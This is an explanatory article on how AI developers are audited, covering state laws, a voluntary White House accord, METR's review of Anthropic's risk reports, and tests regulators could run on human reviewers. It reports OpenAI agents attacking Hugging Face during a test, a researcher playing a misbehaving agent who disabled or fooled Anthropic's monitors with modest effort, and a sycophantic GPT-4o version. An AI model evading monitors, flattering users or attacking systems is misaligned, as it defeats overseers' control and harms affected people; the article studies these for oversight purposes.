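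An earlier version of SB 813 would have distinguished minimum legal compliance from more demanding safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That distinction would be useful for human oversight, where the minimum requirement is often only that someone holds the role.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump that no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

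| | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor may see | After a bad finding | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, subject to independence rules | All materials reasonably necessary, under security limits | Redacted report published; the attorney general may sue over violations | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | Probably what the developer agrees to show | No duty to seek an assessment in the first place | Signed; SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, with certification due by 2028 |
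| White House accord | Left to the companies' own arrangements | Depends on those arrangements | No legal penalty under the accord | Signed and voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, by agreement | Potentially internal systems, by agreement | No legal penalty under the pledge | Pledged in September 2026 |

In every row, the developer has a say in who examines it. Financial auditors work under similar conditions, so an audit can still have value, but the terms of access matter a lot.

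An auditor's independence also depends on its resources. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack using about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Sen. Jerry McNerney's website, says that OpenAI provided the access free and that METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An outside auditor that needs the developer's model to read the evidence may share the model's blind spots, and would struggle if the developer withdrew access.

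### A worked case: METR and Anthropic's risk report

An earlier METR review shows how much an outsider can learn under voluntary terms. In one section of a February 2026 report on the risks from its models, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests of autonomy, so those tests were no longer informative, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

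METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined that human evaluation closely. Anthropic gave METR a confidential supplement with the survey questions, details of how it followed up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of its research. METR also drew on material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions.

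The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even if everyone answered "unlikely", the result could not establish that the risk was very low.

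Five of the 16 participants first gave a less sceptical answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so only 15 participants had done so.

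Following up only with those five could shift the result in one direction, because nobody checked whether any of the other 11 had also misunderstood the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five strongly, but it saw only summaries of those conversations. It also noted that employees could see from the survey's title and introduction that the survey would be used to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and that one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

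METR also objected to the argument itself, saying that ruling out full automation did not rule out the risk. Even if people still set the direction of research, a model that carried out all the engineering and experiments could speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim. METR still accepted the claim because its own tests of the model supported it, as did months of public use without credible reports of automated research. METR had the evidence from public use only because it did its review after the release. If the model had been dangerous, METR's objections would have come too late to prevent the release.

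The resulting changes were small. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to mention that the assumed software improvements were modest. It prepared one review of the original text and another that allowed for these corrections, and recommended that readers use the first. It also advised Anthropic to survey more people, word the questions neutrally and add an answer option such as "below 1%".

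Anthropic's next report, in August, rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is, says the company was noticeably less confident on this point because the best task-based tests no longer registered improvement. That makes the quality of the company's human judgements, and therefore METR's criticisms, more important.

The August report also disclosed a failure outside the section METR had reviewed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters against biological weapons did not run for eleven months on platforms used by about 50,000 contractors. The setting that disabled blocking also disabled logging. February's report had not considered these platforms, and Anthropic later raised that report's estimate of the risk from very low to low.

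The filter's logs were empty, so an auditor working from them would have found nothing. Someone would have had to send a forbidden request through a contractor's account to see whether the filter blocked it. When Anthropic later investigated, a model searched the contractors' messages and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Staff read 92 of these and found no clearly concerning misuse, but that result depends on how reliable the model's search was.

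Anthropic also had one of its own models review a draft of the August report. The model was the least independent reviewer but had the most access. It could search internal messages, documents and code, far more than METR had for its review of the February report. Anthropic published the model's criticism that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can request an outside review but had not done so for this report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), says it should request one next time.

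Even METR's independence had limits. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive material and veto publication of the review. It did neither, and METR wants to remove the general veto from future reviews. METR obtained better terms in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies approved which confidential evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

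Embedded evaluators could find weaknesses that a review of the monitoring policy would miss. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing a misbehaving agent, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

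### How a regulator could tell the difference

Most of these arrangements start with documents, which can expose a formality more easily than they can rule one out. If the log shows that a caseworker approved 400 refusals in an hour, she had an average of nine seconds for each and cannot have read the files. But a log showing three minutes for each would not prove that she read them. An organisation chart proves even less, and the IAPP article warns that many companies offer one as evidence of human oversight.

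A regulator could instead test the reviewers. It could start with the agency's own results on seeded errors, but the agency may have chosen easy ones. The regulator could write ten altered files, based on mistakes discovered on appeal, and add them to the queue unannounced. If passing requires catching at least six, a team that catches 80% of such errors would pass about 97% of the time, and one that catches 20% would pass less than 1% of the time. Ten files are enough to detect a review that is only a formality, but too few to grade a mediocre team, since one that catches 60% would pass about 63% of the time.

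The regulator could also measure the influence that mattered in the SCHUFA case. It would give copies of the same borderline files to different caseworkers, with the assistant appearing to recommend refusal on half the copies and approval on the rest. If caseworkers refused 80% of the first group and 15% of the second, the recommendation would have shifted the refusal rate by 65 percentage points. The difference would be 100 points if they always followed the assistant and zero if they ignored it. A court would still have to decide how large a difference counts as strong influence.

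Neither exercise shows whether a correction reaches the claimant. To check this, the regulator could trace 20 overturned refusals through to payment and ask the agency to suspend the assistant on one subject while an inspector watches.

Auditors need different evidence to check developers' human evaluations. Given METR's experience, they should ask for each participant's first answer, before any follow-up, and for the full exchange that changed it. They could also ask for a list of every objection that expert testers raised before a release and what the company did about each one. For the flattering version of GPT-4o, that list would have included the testers' doubts.

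An Illinois auditor could probably obtain this material as reasonably necessary to judge a company's internal controls, at least if the company's framework relies on human review. But the law does not require the auditor to request it, or explicitly authorize the auditor to plant errors or run experiments on the company's staff. The AI Act's requirement of effective oversight gives European regulators a stronger legal argument for such tests, but only for high-risk systems and not before December 2027. Until then, an agency that wants to know whether its reviewers would pass has to test them itself, which Green recommends doing before adopting the system.
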